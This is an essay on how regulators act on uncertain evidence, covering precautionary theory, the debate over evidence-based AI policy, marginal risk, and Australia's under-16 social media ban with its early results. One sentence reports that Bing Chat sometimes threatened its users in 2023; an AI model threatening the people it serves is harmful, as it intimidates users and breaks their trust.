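Expecting better research has two opposing effects on how much a society consumes now. The society will be able to match its later consumption to the true danger, so it expects to be better off and can consume more now. But its later exposure will also vary more, because it will consume more after good news and less after bad. A prudent society guards against that added uncertainty by consuming less now.

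Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. If v is people's utility from consumption, risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, a measure of how much people dislike risk, and prudence is P = −v‴/v″, a measure of how much they save when the future becomes riskier. In the standard case where v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), A is γ/c and P is (γ+1)/c, so P is greater than 2A only when γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible.

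They then added irreversibility by assuming that society can't remove the toxic substance faster than it decays naturally. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and this constraint cut it further, to less than 2. With γ at 2, better information and the constraint had opposite effects on consumption.

Economic theory supports extra caution today mainly where exposure builds up and can't be undone, as with asbestos and carbon dioxide. A social media feed might fit that description if years of use change which accounts people follow, as the experiment on X suggests. A deepfake released the day before an election doesn't fit it, though it may do damage in other ways.

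A regulator may also be able to limit exposure while it learns. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator who can release an algorithm at once or test it in a restricted setting before deciding whether to release or withdraw it. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society. A tax on harmful algorithms does not, because developers and the regulator disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Limited testing is less useful for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system.

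### When nobody knows the probability

A regulator can sometimes act despite uncertainty about p. If it thinks the probability is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, it can use the average, 16%, and require the safeguards. The decision is harder when nobody has any basis for a figure. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and *‘We simply do not know’* mentions AI as a possible example.

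One response is the maximin rule, under which the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, doing nothing could lose 20, the reporting duty 18.1, the safeguards 11 and the ban 10, so the regulator would choose the ban. Another is minimax regret, under which the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. A ban wastes 8 if the harm is imaginary, and doing nothing loses 10 more than a ban if the harm is real. The safeguards are never more than 1 worse than the best choice, so the regulator would choose them.

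These two rules can therefore lead to very different laws from the same facts. Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is, so it treats a remote possibility like a near certainty. *'We simply do not know'* warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs and risks of its own, or rule out "miracles" such as very large benefits from a new technology.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when the probabilities are unknown, the precaution requires giving up very little and is sure to work, and any alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that the decision is then so easy that many other rules would lead to the same choice.

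A regulator who doesn't name a probability still relies on one. Anyone who rejects the safeguards at these costs is acting as if p were below 10%. It is usually better to state the figure so that others can dispute it.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before science establishes the harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how the principle began in environmental policy and has since spread to public health and to dangerous technologies more generally. The Rio Declaration contains a weak version, which says only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 adopted a stronger version, which says that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

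Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle. He calls it a truism, though a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll wanted no costly steps on global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. He objects to the strong version, under which any plausible risk is enough to forbid something, because it "leads in no direction at all". A country that gives up nuclear power because of the risk of an accident may burn more coal, which harms health and warms the climate, so the strong version forbids both nuclear power and its replacement. He thinks people miss this because they look at one danger at a time.

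Strict precaution has the same problem with social media feeds, because it could justify banning both ranked and chronological ones. Ranked feeds may polarise voters, and the chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment carried more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one.

Some defenders of the principle reply that it should apply only to risks that pass a minimum level of evidence. Steel points out that this fails whenever the precaution's side effects pass the same level. Others would consider only the danger at hand, so a doctor prescribing antibiotics before surgery would consider infection but not resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this too, arguing that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible harm just because it belongs to another discussion.

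Steel's answer is proportionality, which means that a regulator must not justify a precaution by a standard that would also rule out that precaution. Among the measures that pass this test, the regulator should prefer the least burdensome. "Restrict any feed that might harm democracy" fails because it would restrict every feed. "Restrict any feature that good experiments have shown to increase hostility" might pass, if the replacement feature hasn't been shown to do the same. Proportionality answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence, but it also moves some way towards Sunstein's position, because the regulator has to examine the risks of the precaution as carefully as those of the product.

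The threshold deals with the problem only if someone remembers to look for the harms a rule causes and count them as part of C. Even a coherent principle can be abused. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that people can use it for demagogy or to protect domestic industries.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, days before California's governor vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI models, 17 researchers, including Bommasani and Arora, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a significant law passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They still wanted more transparency from developers, reports of harmful incidents and a blueprint setting out in advance which policies should follow if particular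 capabilities or harms appeared. People who disagree about what AI will do could agree on such a blueprint.

A costly rule needs a high probability of harm to justify it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) doesn't really dispute this, but argues that the available evidence is biased, so a regulator who waits for evidence will systematically neglect some risks.

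The evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group while subtler biases remain. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was destroyed on the tenth, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. Finally, much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

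Casper and colleagues also criticise the statement because five of its 17 authors had unlisted ties to AI companies. The statement later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers deserved to know this, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Their main proposal distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register powerful models, assess their risks and report incidents, because these produce the missing evidence.

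A reporting duty can be worth adopting even if it prevents no harm directly. Suppose p is 8%, so the safeguards are not yet worth their cost. If the duty would reveal whether the harm was real, the regulator could then require the safeguards only if they were needed, for an expected gain of 0.08 × 9, or 0.72. The duty would be worth adopting at any cost below that. Its value is greatest, at 0.9, when p is 10% and the regulator is undecided. It is zero if nobody reads the reports or if no report could change the decision.

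Some people fear that reporting will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply, convincingly, that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. Companies also object that process rules are a burden, and Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. This reply is weaker because it doesn't apply to smaller developers, and because an independent risk assessment costs far more than registration, though both count as process.

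The two camps have since moved closer. Bommasani and four others who wrote the statement later worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested after the veto. The report accepts forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. It repeats an international panel's warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, and recommends rules that generate evidence.

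The two sides still disagree about how soon to act and what a gap in the evidence means. The 2024 statement called for more rigorous studies before governments settled which models a law should cover, and objected that no solid evidence supported existing thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues would use such thresholds now for registration, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. They are also more inclined to see missing evidence as a sign that companies have not disclosed it or researchers have not looked. Nobody has defined "highly committal", so the same duty to hire outside assessors could seem modest to one side and drastic to the other.

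Other critics think the debate is too general. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that rules for specific uses would manage the risks of large language models better than broad precautionary frameworks. L is easier to estimate for a chatbot that gives medical advice than for a general-purpose model. However, rules for specific uses would miss dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with a cyberattack that no approved product was meant to provide.

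### Marginal risk

Both of Bommasani's teams recommend judging AI by its marginal risk, as Kapoor and Narayanan did with deepfakes. Suppose fraudsters send 10,000 scam emails and fool 100 people. With an AI model writing the emails, they fool 120. The marginal harm is the 20 extra victims. In the threshold formula, L should include only those 20, because a rule on AI can't protect the 100 people who would have been fooled anyway.

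But if AI also makes emails so cheap that fraudsters send ten times as many, they fool 1,200 people, and the marginal harm is 1,100 more victims. An estimate based on a single email would miss most of that harm.

People disagree more about using marginal risk as a condition for acting. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Casper and colleagues respond that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. A government that waited for certainty might wait indefinitely.

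The choice of baseline matters too. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues compares AI's risks with those "society is accustomed to" from earlier technology, but people can get used to a level of risk that is too high. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a growing risk. If ten successive models each made fraudsters 20% more successful than the one before, no single increase would look alarming, yet fraudsters would end up about six times as successful. Regulators can avoid this by comparing every model with the same starting point.

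### Late warnings and false alarms

Supporters of early action often cite tobacco. Industry figures spent decades arguing that the evidence wasn't strong enough, and Casper and colleagues find the same pattern in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". A company can use that demand to stall, though others make it in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the tobacco and oil industries, but say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

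The European Environment Agency has collected many cases of warnings that governments ignored. The first volume of the collection contained only such cases, so it could not show how often early warnings turn out to be wrong. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they thought suitable.

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. The evidence showed a real risk in about a third of them and was unsettled in another third. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation, trade-offs between two risks, or cases where critics had considered only part of the danger, and only four of the 88 were genuine false alarms.

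This suggests that critics exaggerate how often precaution goes wrong, but the count depends on a strict definition. A case counted only if regulators had acted and there was at least 67% confidence that the risk they suspected didn't exist. A columnist for Cambridge Network, a British business network, objected to this definition. It excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, although vaccination rates in Britain fell. Neither collection is a random sample. A fair comparison would follow every warning raised in a given year, whatever came of it.

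The clearest of the four false alarms is the American swine flu programme of 1976. A virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic sickened twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme, because recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, at several times the usual rate. The epidemic never came, but federal, state and local agencies spent about $124 million, and lawsuits cost roughly another $100 million.

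The decision was not obviously wrong, though, because a precaution can be a reasonable bet even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the US about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. At the final cost of about $224 million, the threshold would have been around 11%, leaving aside the deaths and injuries from the vaccine.

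The better criticism is that officials barely considered a cheaper option, which was to produce the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. One of the government's vaccine advisers suggested this. Others worried that distribution would then take too long, but the committee never really discussed it. Storing the vaccine would have cost more than doing nothing, but it would have let officials decide later whether to vaccinate.

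False alarms also do harm that is hard to see. In the US, official caution and public reluctance held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for years after experts had judged it safe for consumers. Hansen and Tickner cite an official estimate that its benefits would probably be more than twice its costs. Nobody can identify the people it would have saved from food poisoning, so they can't sue as a smoker with lung cancer can. Delaying an AI system that would have improved diagnosis or caught fraud may likewise harm people nobody can identify.

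Neither history closely matches AI. Tobacco was already causing deaths that researchers could count, while the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. But tobacco companies knew more than they disclosed, which is a good argument for making AI developers share what they know. The swine flu case supports preparing early and delaying the most expensive step while there is still time to learn more.

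## What happened when governments acted on disputed evidence?

Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, although researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. The results so far show more about how hard the law is to enforce than about whether the fear behind it was justified. American and European judges have reached very different conclusions about how much proof such a rule needs.

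### The evidence on teenagers' mental health

Most studies compare how much teenagers use social media with how they feel. *Connected but at Risk*, a 2025 review, notes that in analyses of several large datasets, digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing. That is a correlation of about 0.06, which the review calls trivially small.

Other reviews find stronger links. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders* pooled 68 results from 24 studies and found a correlation of about 0.21, which would account for roughly 4.5% of the variation. It covered risk factors in social media use rather than all technology use, which may explain part of the difference. The studies' results also varied so much that their average is a poor guide to any particular group of teenagers.

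Many of the underlying studies are weak. *Time Out*, a review of research that measured something other than hours of use, found that 70 of its 84 studies recruited whoever was easiest to reach and 61 surveyed people only once, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

Researchers in Melbourne got stronger evidence by surveying the same children every year. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* compared how much 1,195 of them said they used social media in one year with their mental health in the next. High depressive symptoms were 6.3 percentage points more common among those who used it for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than an hour (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the children, but heavy users may also differ in ways that nobody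 measured. If the whole difference is causal, about one heavy user in 16 has high depressive symptoms because of the extra use, which could matter to many families even if social media explains only a small share of the variation in mental health.

Experiments are better at showing cause. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. Cutting down or quitting reduced symptoms of depression by about 0.25 s.d. (interval 0.10 to 0.41), even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. That is several times larger than the effects of leaving Facebook on political attitudes. However, participants in such trials know which group they are in, so some may feel better because they expect to. They are also typically adults, as Felton notes.

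The British government ran pilots in which 13- to 17-year-olds limited social media to 15 minutes a day, stayed off it from 9pm to 7am or deleted the apps. The official report, *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), warns that the study was small and qualitative and not designed to establish cause and effect.

### Jonathan Haidt and his critics

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of age limits. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls, and proposes a minimum age of 16 for social media.

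Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book for *Nature* and disputed its central claim. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects as large as Haidt suggests and had found a mix of no effects, small effects and conflicting results. Teenagers who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or use it differently. Odgers also pointed to other possible causes of distress, such as economic hardship and exposure to violence, and worried that blaming phones would distract governments from these problems.

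Haidt replied that studies of individuals miss most of the harm because of spillovers between friends, as Felton also argues. This is a fair criticism of the trials, but it doesn't make the weaker correlational studies more reliable. The evidence on girls is less clear than the book implies. In *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults*, Lien and Feng (2026) analysed 59 studies with 547,697 participants and found that gender made no significant difference to the results.

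Haidt and Odgers disagree about the data and about the consequences of being wrong. Haidt has argued that protecting children should require only the standard of proof used in civil courts, that a claim is more likely true than not. Odgers thinks a mistaken diagnosis would itself hurt children. In the threshold formula, p × e × L > C, they disagree about both p, the probability that the harm is real, and C, the cost of acting.

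The evidence probably favours a position between theirs. Heavy use seems to worsen some teenagers' mental health, particularly in early adolescence, but nobody has shown that social media accounts for most of the rise in teenage depression.

### How Australia justified its law

In November 2024, Australia's Parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. The government described it as a way to delay children's exposure to online harms while they develop. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, judged that the law covered ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children can still watch videos on services that don't require a login.

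Supporters of the law often cite a study that the government commissioned. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical journal editorial, reports that the study found 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70% had seen harmful content, more than half had experienced cyberbullying and 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. The figures are alarming, but the study appeared in 2025, after Parliament had passed the law. They also measure only exposure, so they can't show how much of it the law would prevent.

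Experts were divided, and in October 2024 more than 140 academics and representatives of children's organisations signed an open letter that called a ban too blunt an instrument. A parliamentary committee had described the balance between the benefits and harms of social media as a "wicked problem". But the law was popular, and the case for it was essentially precautionary. A serious harm was plausible, and the government judged that waiting for better evidence was riskier than acting.

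In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested some of the assumptions behind the law on 365 children, aged just under 13 on average, in the six weeks before it took effect. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, as the government's case would predict. But age of first use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety, and anxious children may start earlier. The children were also relatively well-off and urban.

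More worryingly, only 25% of the children who used social media planned to stop. Another 35% intended to keep an account by getting around the restrictions, and 34% intended to keep using social media without one.

### What has happened since December 2025

Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The total had passed five million by June 2026. These totals don't show how many children lost access, because one child can hold several accounts and open new ones. Surveys of the children themselves suggested much less success than the totals did.

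eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest, which the law did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
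| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had parents who did not know they used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth and use by about a twentieth. The most common explanation for how children kept their accounts, given by 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Also, 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Few used a VPN, software that hides a user's location, or asked a parent for help. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes platforms that let children repeat the same age check until they passed it.

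*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much the same. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 when the law took effect. After three months, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

To estimate the law's effect, Barnes and colleagues compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden rise in use at 16 would be evidence that the law was reducing use among younger teenagers. They found no clear evidence of a rise, but they had planned the study to detect a very large effect, in which 90% of teenagers on one side of the threshold used social media daily and only 45% on the other. For time spent on social media, the study had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5 s.d.,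 and less for smaller effects. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The null result is good evidence that the law did not greatly change teenagers' habits within three months, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

In the eSafety survey, some children reported using messaging apps and online games more often than before. Girls used messaging apps more but didn't use social media less often, so for them messaging seems to have added to social media use rather than replaced it. Boys used social media less often. Slightly more children used Reddit, which the law covers, and BeReal, a photo-sharing app that isn't on eSafety's list.

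Sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing did not measurably change. When asked directly, 65.4% of the children said the law had not affected them, while 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Children were doing more homework by the second survey, but this may be because the first survey took place near the start of the summer holidays and the second during term.

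The change in what children think is normal may be the most encouraging result for Haidt's side. The share who thought children without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If the harm comes partly from everyone being online at once, children who are less convinced that everyone is there might eventually find it easier to leave. eSafety cautions that publicity about the law may explain the shift, since so few children had stopped using social media.

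### What nobody knows yet

The law has mostly not kept children off social media, so these results do not show whether keeping them off improves their mental health. Use fell by only 4.4 percentage points. Even if every child who stopped had gained the 0.25 s.d. that May and colleagues found, the average for all children would have risen by about 0.01 s.d., which is too small for a survey of 803 children to detect.

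Amrit Kaur Purba, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the Barnes paper, makes the same distinction between a policy and its implementation, according to BMJ Group. Other experts drew stronger conclusions. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the Australian studies all suggest "a simple ban is ineffective". That fairly describes the first three months, but most platforms had barely enforced the ban, so the studies provide little evidence about how an enforced ban would work.

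The three-month survey also omitted several harms the government had cited. It covered compulsive use but left harmful content and other online risks to the six-month survey. Nobody has established whether children who moved to messaging apps and games are safer there, or whether the law has cut off isolated children from people who support them. A child who is ten today and never opens an account may benefit far more than a 15-year-old who loses one, but it will take years to find out.

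More evidence is coming. Barnes and colleagues planned a follow-up for December 2026. eSafety was due to finish its 12-month survey that month and will survey children again after two years. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to use four surveys to follow the mental health of children the team had surveyed before the law took effect. The government is due to review the law within two years of its start.

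The government has not waited for any of this. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is reasonable as a point about enforcement, since few people would abolish the drinking age because some teenagers drink. It is less persuasive as a point about harm, because the evidence that alcohol is harmful is much stronger. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government announced it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand proof of what companies had done. By October, the regulator was preparing court cases against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026).

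### The countries that followed

Other governments acted before the Australian results were available. Britain announced its own ban for under-16s on 15 June 2026, nine days before the *BMJ* published the Barnes study. By July, more than 20 countries had adopted or proposed restrictions and five had them in force, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. France's National Assembly has voted for a minimum age of 15. Brazil instead requires platforms to link under-16s' accounts to their parents'.

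Britain has learned something from Australia's difficulties with its social media ban. Online safety minister Kanishka Narayan said Britain would require "highly effective age assurance" instead of reasonable steps, according to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*.

Fewer countries want a full ban on social media for children than headlines suggest. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that most prefer rules on how platforms design their services. In *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026), the OECD warns that differing national rules could make children's protection depend on where they live.

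### What American courts accept

American legislatures that restrict media on disputed evidence have to convince courts as well as voters, because the First Amendment protects most of what people read, watch and play. In 2005, California banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because California had not shown that the ban served a compelling interest and was no broader than necessary, which is the test for laws that restrict speech based on its content.

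California relied on psychologists who had linked violent games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that nearly all this research showed correlation rather than causation, and that the effects were small and about the same as those of television violence, which the state had not restricted. California argued that legislators could choose between competing studies, but Scalia answered that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that judges lack the expertise to settle such disputes and that the Court should have deferred to the legislature.

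It would be hard to meet that test with the evidence on social media and teenagers, which is largely correlational and shows small average effects. In 2024, a federal judge in Utah blocked the state's social media law partly because Utah had not shown a clear causal link between social media and poor mental health. According to Reuters' *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access*, several other states that require parental consent have also faced free-speech challenges.

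More recent rulings leave states some room to regulate. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages. The Court applied a more lenient test and did not require new proof of harm, because states may already keep such material from children. In September 2025, a federal appeals court mostly refused to block a California law against giving minors "addictive" personalised feeds without parental consent, because the companies had not shown that such feeds are generally protected speech. How much evidence a state needs may depend less on the quality of the studies than on whether judges consider a feed algorithm to be speech.

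Juries in civil cases use the more forgiving standard that Haidt favours. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a separate case. The judge had ruled before the Los Angeles trial that most of the plaintiffs' experts could testify that social media can harm young people's mental health. The jury had to weigh their evidence against that of the companies' experts, then decide whether the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the woman's harm, though not necessarily the only cause.

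A jury awarded $6 million in a social media addiction case against Meta and Google. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July the companies appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

The verdict is consistent with the studies, because a platform can seriously harm one heavy user while the average effect on teenagers is small. Jurors can also examine one person's history and a company's internal documents, which researchers rarely see. But because the verdict concerns one person, a regulator shouldn't treat it as an estimate of how many teenagers social media harms.

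Large damages can also change products as much as a law would, without the proof that *Brown* requires of legislators. Techdirt has often criticised Meta, but its *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) urged people to think harder about what they were celebrating. One worry is that a company afraid of lawsuits over its design will also remove lawful speech.

Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, but its constitution implies a freedom of political communication, and judges ask whether a law that burdens it is proportionate to a legitimate aim. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the High Court heard two challenges to the social media age limit in November 2026, one from a rights group and one from Reddit. Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out", according to AsiaOne's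 *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

### What European law accepts

European courts let governments act on much less evidence. The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to feed to make livestock grow faster. In 1998 the EU withdrew its authorisation, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. Pfizer, the only producer, sued to overturn the withdrawal.

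The court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that a risk need not be fully proved, but must have adequate support in the scientific data available at the time and can't be "purely hypothetical" or rest on conjecture. Officials must first have experts assess the risk, but may depart from the experts' advice if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political matter, but the goal can't be zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product is completely safe.

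*Pfizer* differs from *Brown* mostly in who lost when the evidence was unclear, which was the company in Europe and the state in California. The research on teenagers would probably meet the *Pfizer* test for risk, since a ten-year cohort study and ten randomised trials go well beyond conjecture. Australia's law might have more trouble with proportionality, because a court would ask whether a milder rule could have achieved the same aim. *Pfizer* also concerned a feed additive, and European judges look more closely at measures that restrict expression.

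The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to platforms. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their design, including their recommendation algorithms. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on elections, civic debate, public health, minors and mental wellbeing. Platforms must take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks and undergo an independent audit every year. They can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they break the rules.

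Regulators don't have to prove that a contested harm has happened before this duty applies. Facebook could cite the 2020 experiments as evidence that its feed does not polarise voters, but it would still have to include polarisation in its assessment. It would also have to consider the later evidence from X that an algorithm can shift opinions without increasing dislike between parties.

The European Commission has used the duty to assess risks against a product whose harm nobody had measured. TikTok Lite rewarded people for watching videos. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching the app in France and Spain without first assessing its risks, including addiction among children. That August, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess adequately how features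 such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users' wellbeing.

The main weakness is that each company writes its own assessment and has little reason to look hard for harms that would oblige it to change a profitable feature. The law also sets no numerical threshold for when a risk becomes systemic. A company could satisfy an auditor with a long, careful-looking document that makes no one safer.

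### When acting early pays

Australia's experience shows how much the case for a rule depends on e, the share of the harm that the rule prevents. In the earlier example, safeguards that cost $1 billion and prevented half of a $20 billion loss were worth adopting if the chance that the harm was real exceeded 10%. If they prevented only 5% of the loss, which is roughly how much use of restricted platforms fell in Australia, they would break even only if the harm were certain. If they prevented 25%, the threshold would be 20%. A weakly enforced rule also costs less, because fewer people lose anything, but governments that argue only about whether social media is harmful can easily overlook whether their rule will work.

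Australia had good reason to doubt that its rule would work quickly, and could have learned more before the rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Three-quarters of the social media users whom Bilston and colleagues surveyed said they would keep using it, and a trial with a few thousand children might have shown that they could retake an age check until they passed. Disputed evidence of harm can justify an early rule, but the government should still test whether the rule works.

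Acting is also much easier before people depend on a product. TikTok withdrew its rewards scheme within months of launching it, whereas half of Australian children aged 10 to 15 already had accounts on the restricted platforms when the law took effect. Intervening early in a product's spread usually causes fewer problems than intervening early in the research on it, though regulators will sometimes stop products that would have turned out to be harmless.

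A government that has passed a popular law is unlikely to repeal it because of disappointing results. Australia responded to such results with larger fines. That may be right, since the results so far are mostly about enforcement, but supporters could keep blaming enforcement indefinitely. A government that acts on disputed evidence should say in advance how far children's use would have to fall for the law to have had a fair test, and what it would do if their mental health still didn't improve.

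## How can a regulator learn while it acts?

Australia's age limit took effect nationwide on one day, so researchers had no under-16s outside the law to compare with those inside it. Comparing them with slightly older teenagers gave only weak evidence of the law's effects. The government could have learned more if it had planned to. Evidence-seeking rules, such as a duty to report accidents or to open records to researchers, exist mainly to produce information. A regulator can also build a test into an ordinary rule by introducing it in stages or giving it an end date.

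### Access to platform data

Researchers long relied on free tools that companies could withdraw at will. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platform data.

For public data, such as posts that anyone can see, researchers apply to the platform itself. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only what they need to study systemic risks (European Commission, 2025).

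Companies resisted these provisions. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said platforms had argued that their data were too sensitive to trust to researchers, although they regularly sell the same data to customers. Platforms also apply the law very differently. Bruns notes elsewhere that X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters.

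In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X then promised to process researchers' applications faster, charge nothing and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically. A board of national regulators called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 (EUbusiness, 2026, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*). X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an audit, so nobody yet knows whether the fine worked.

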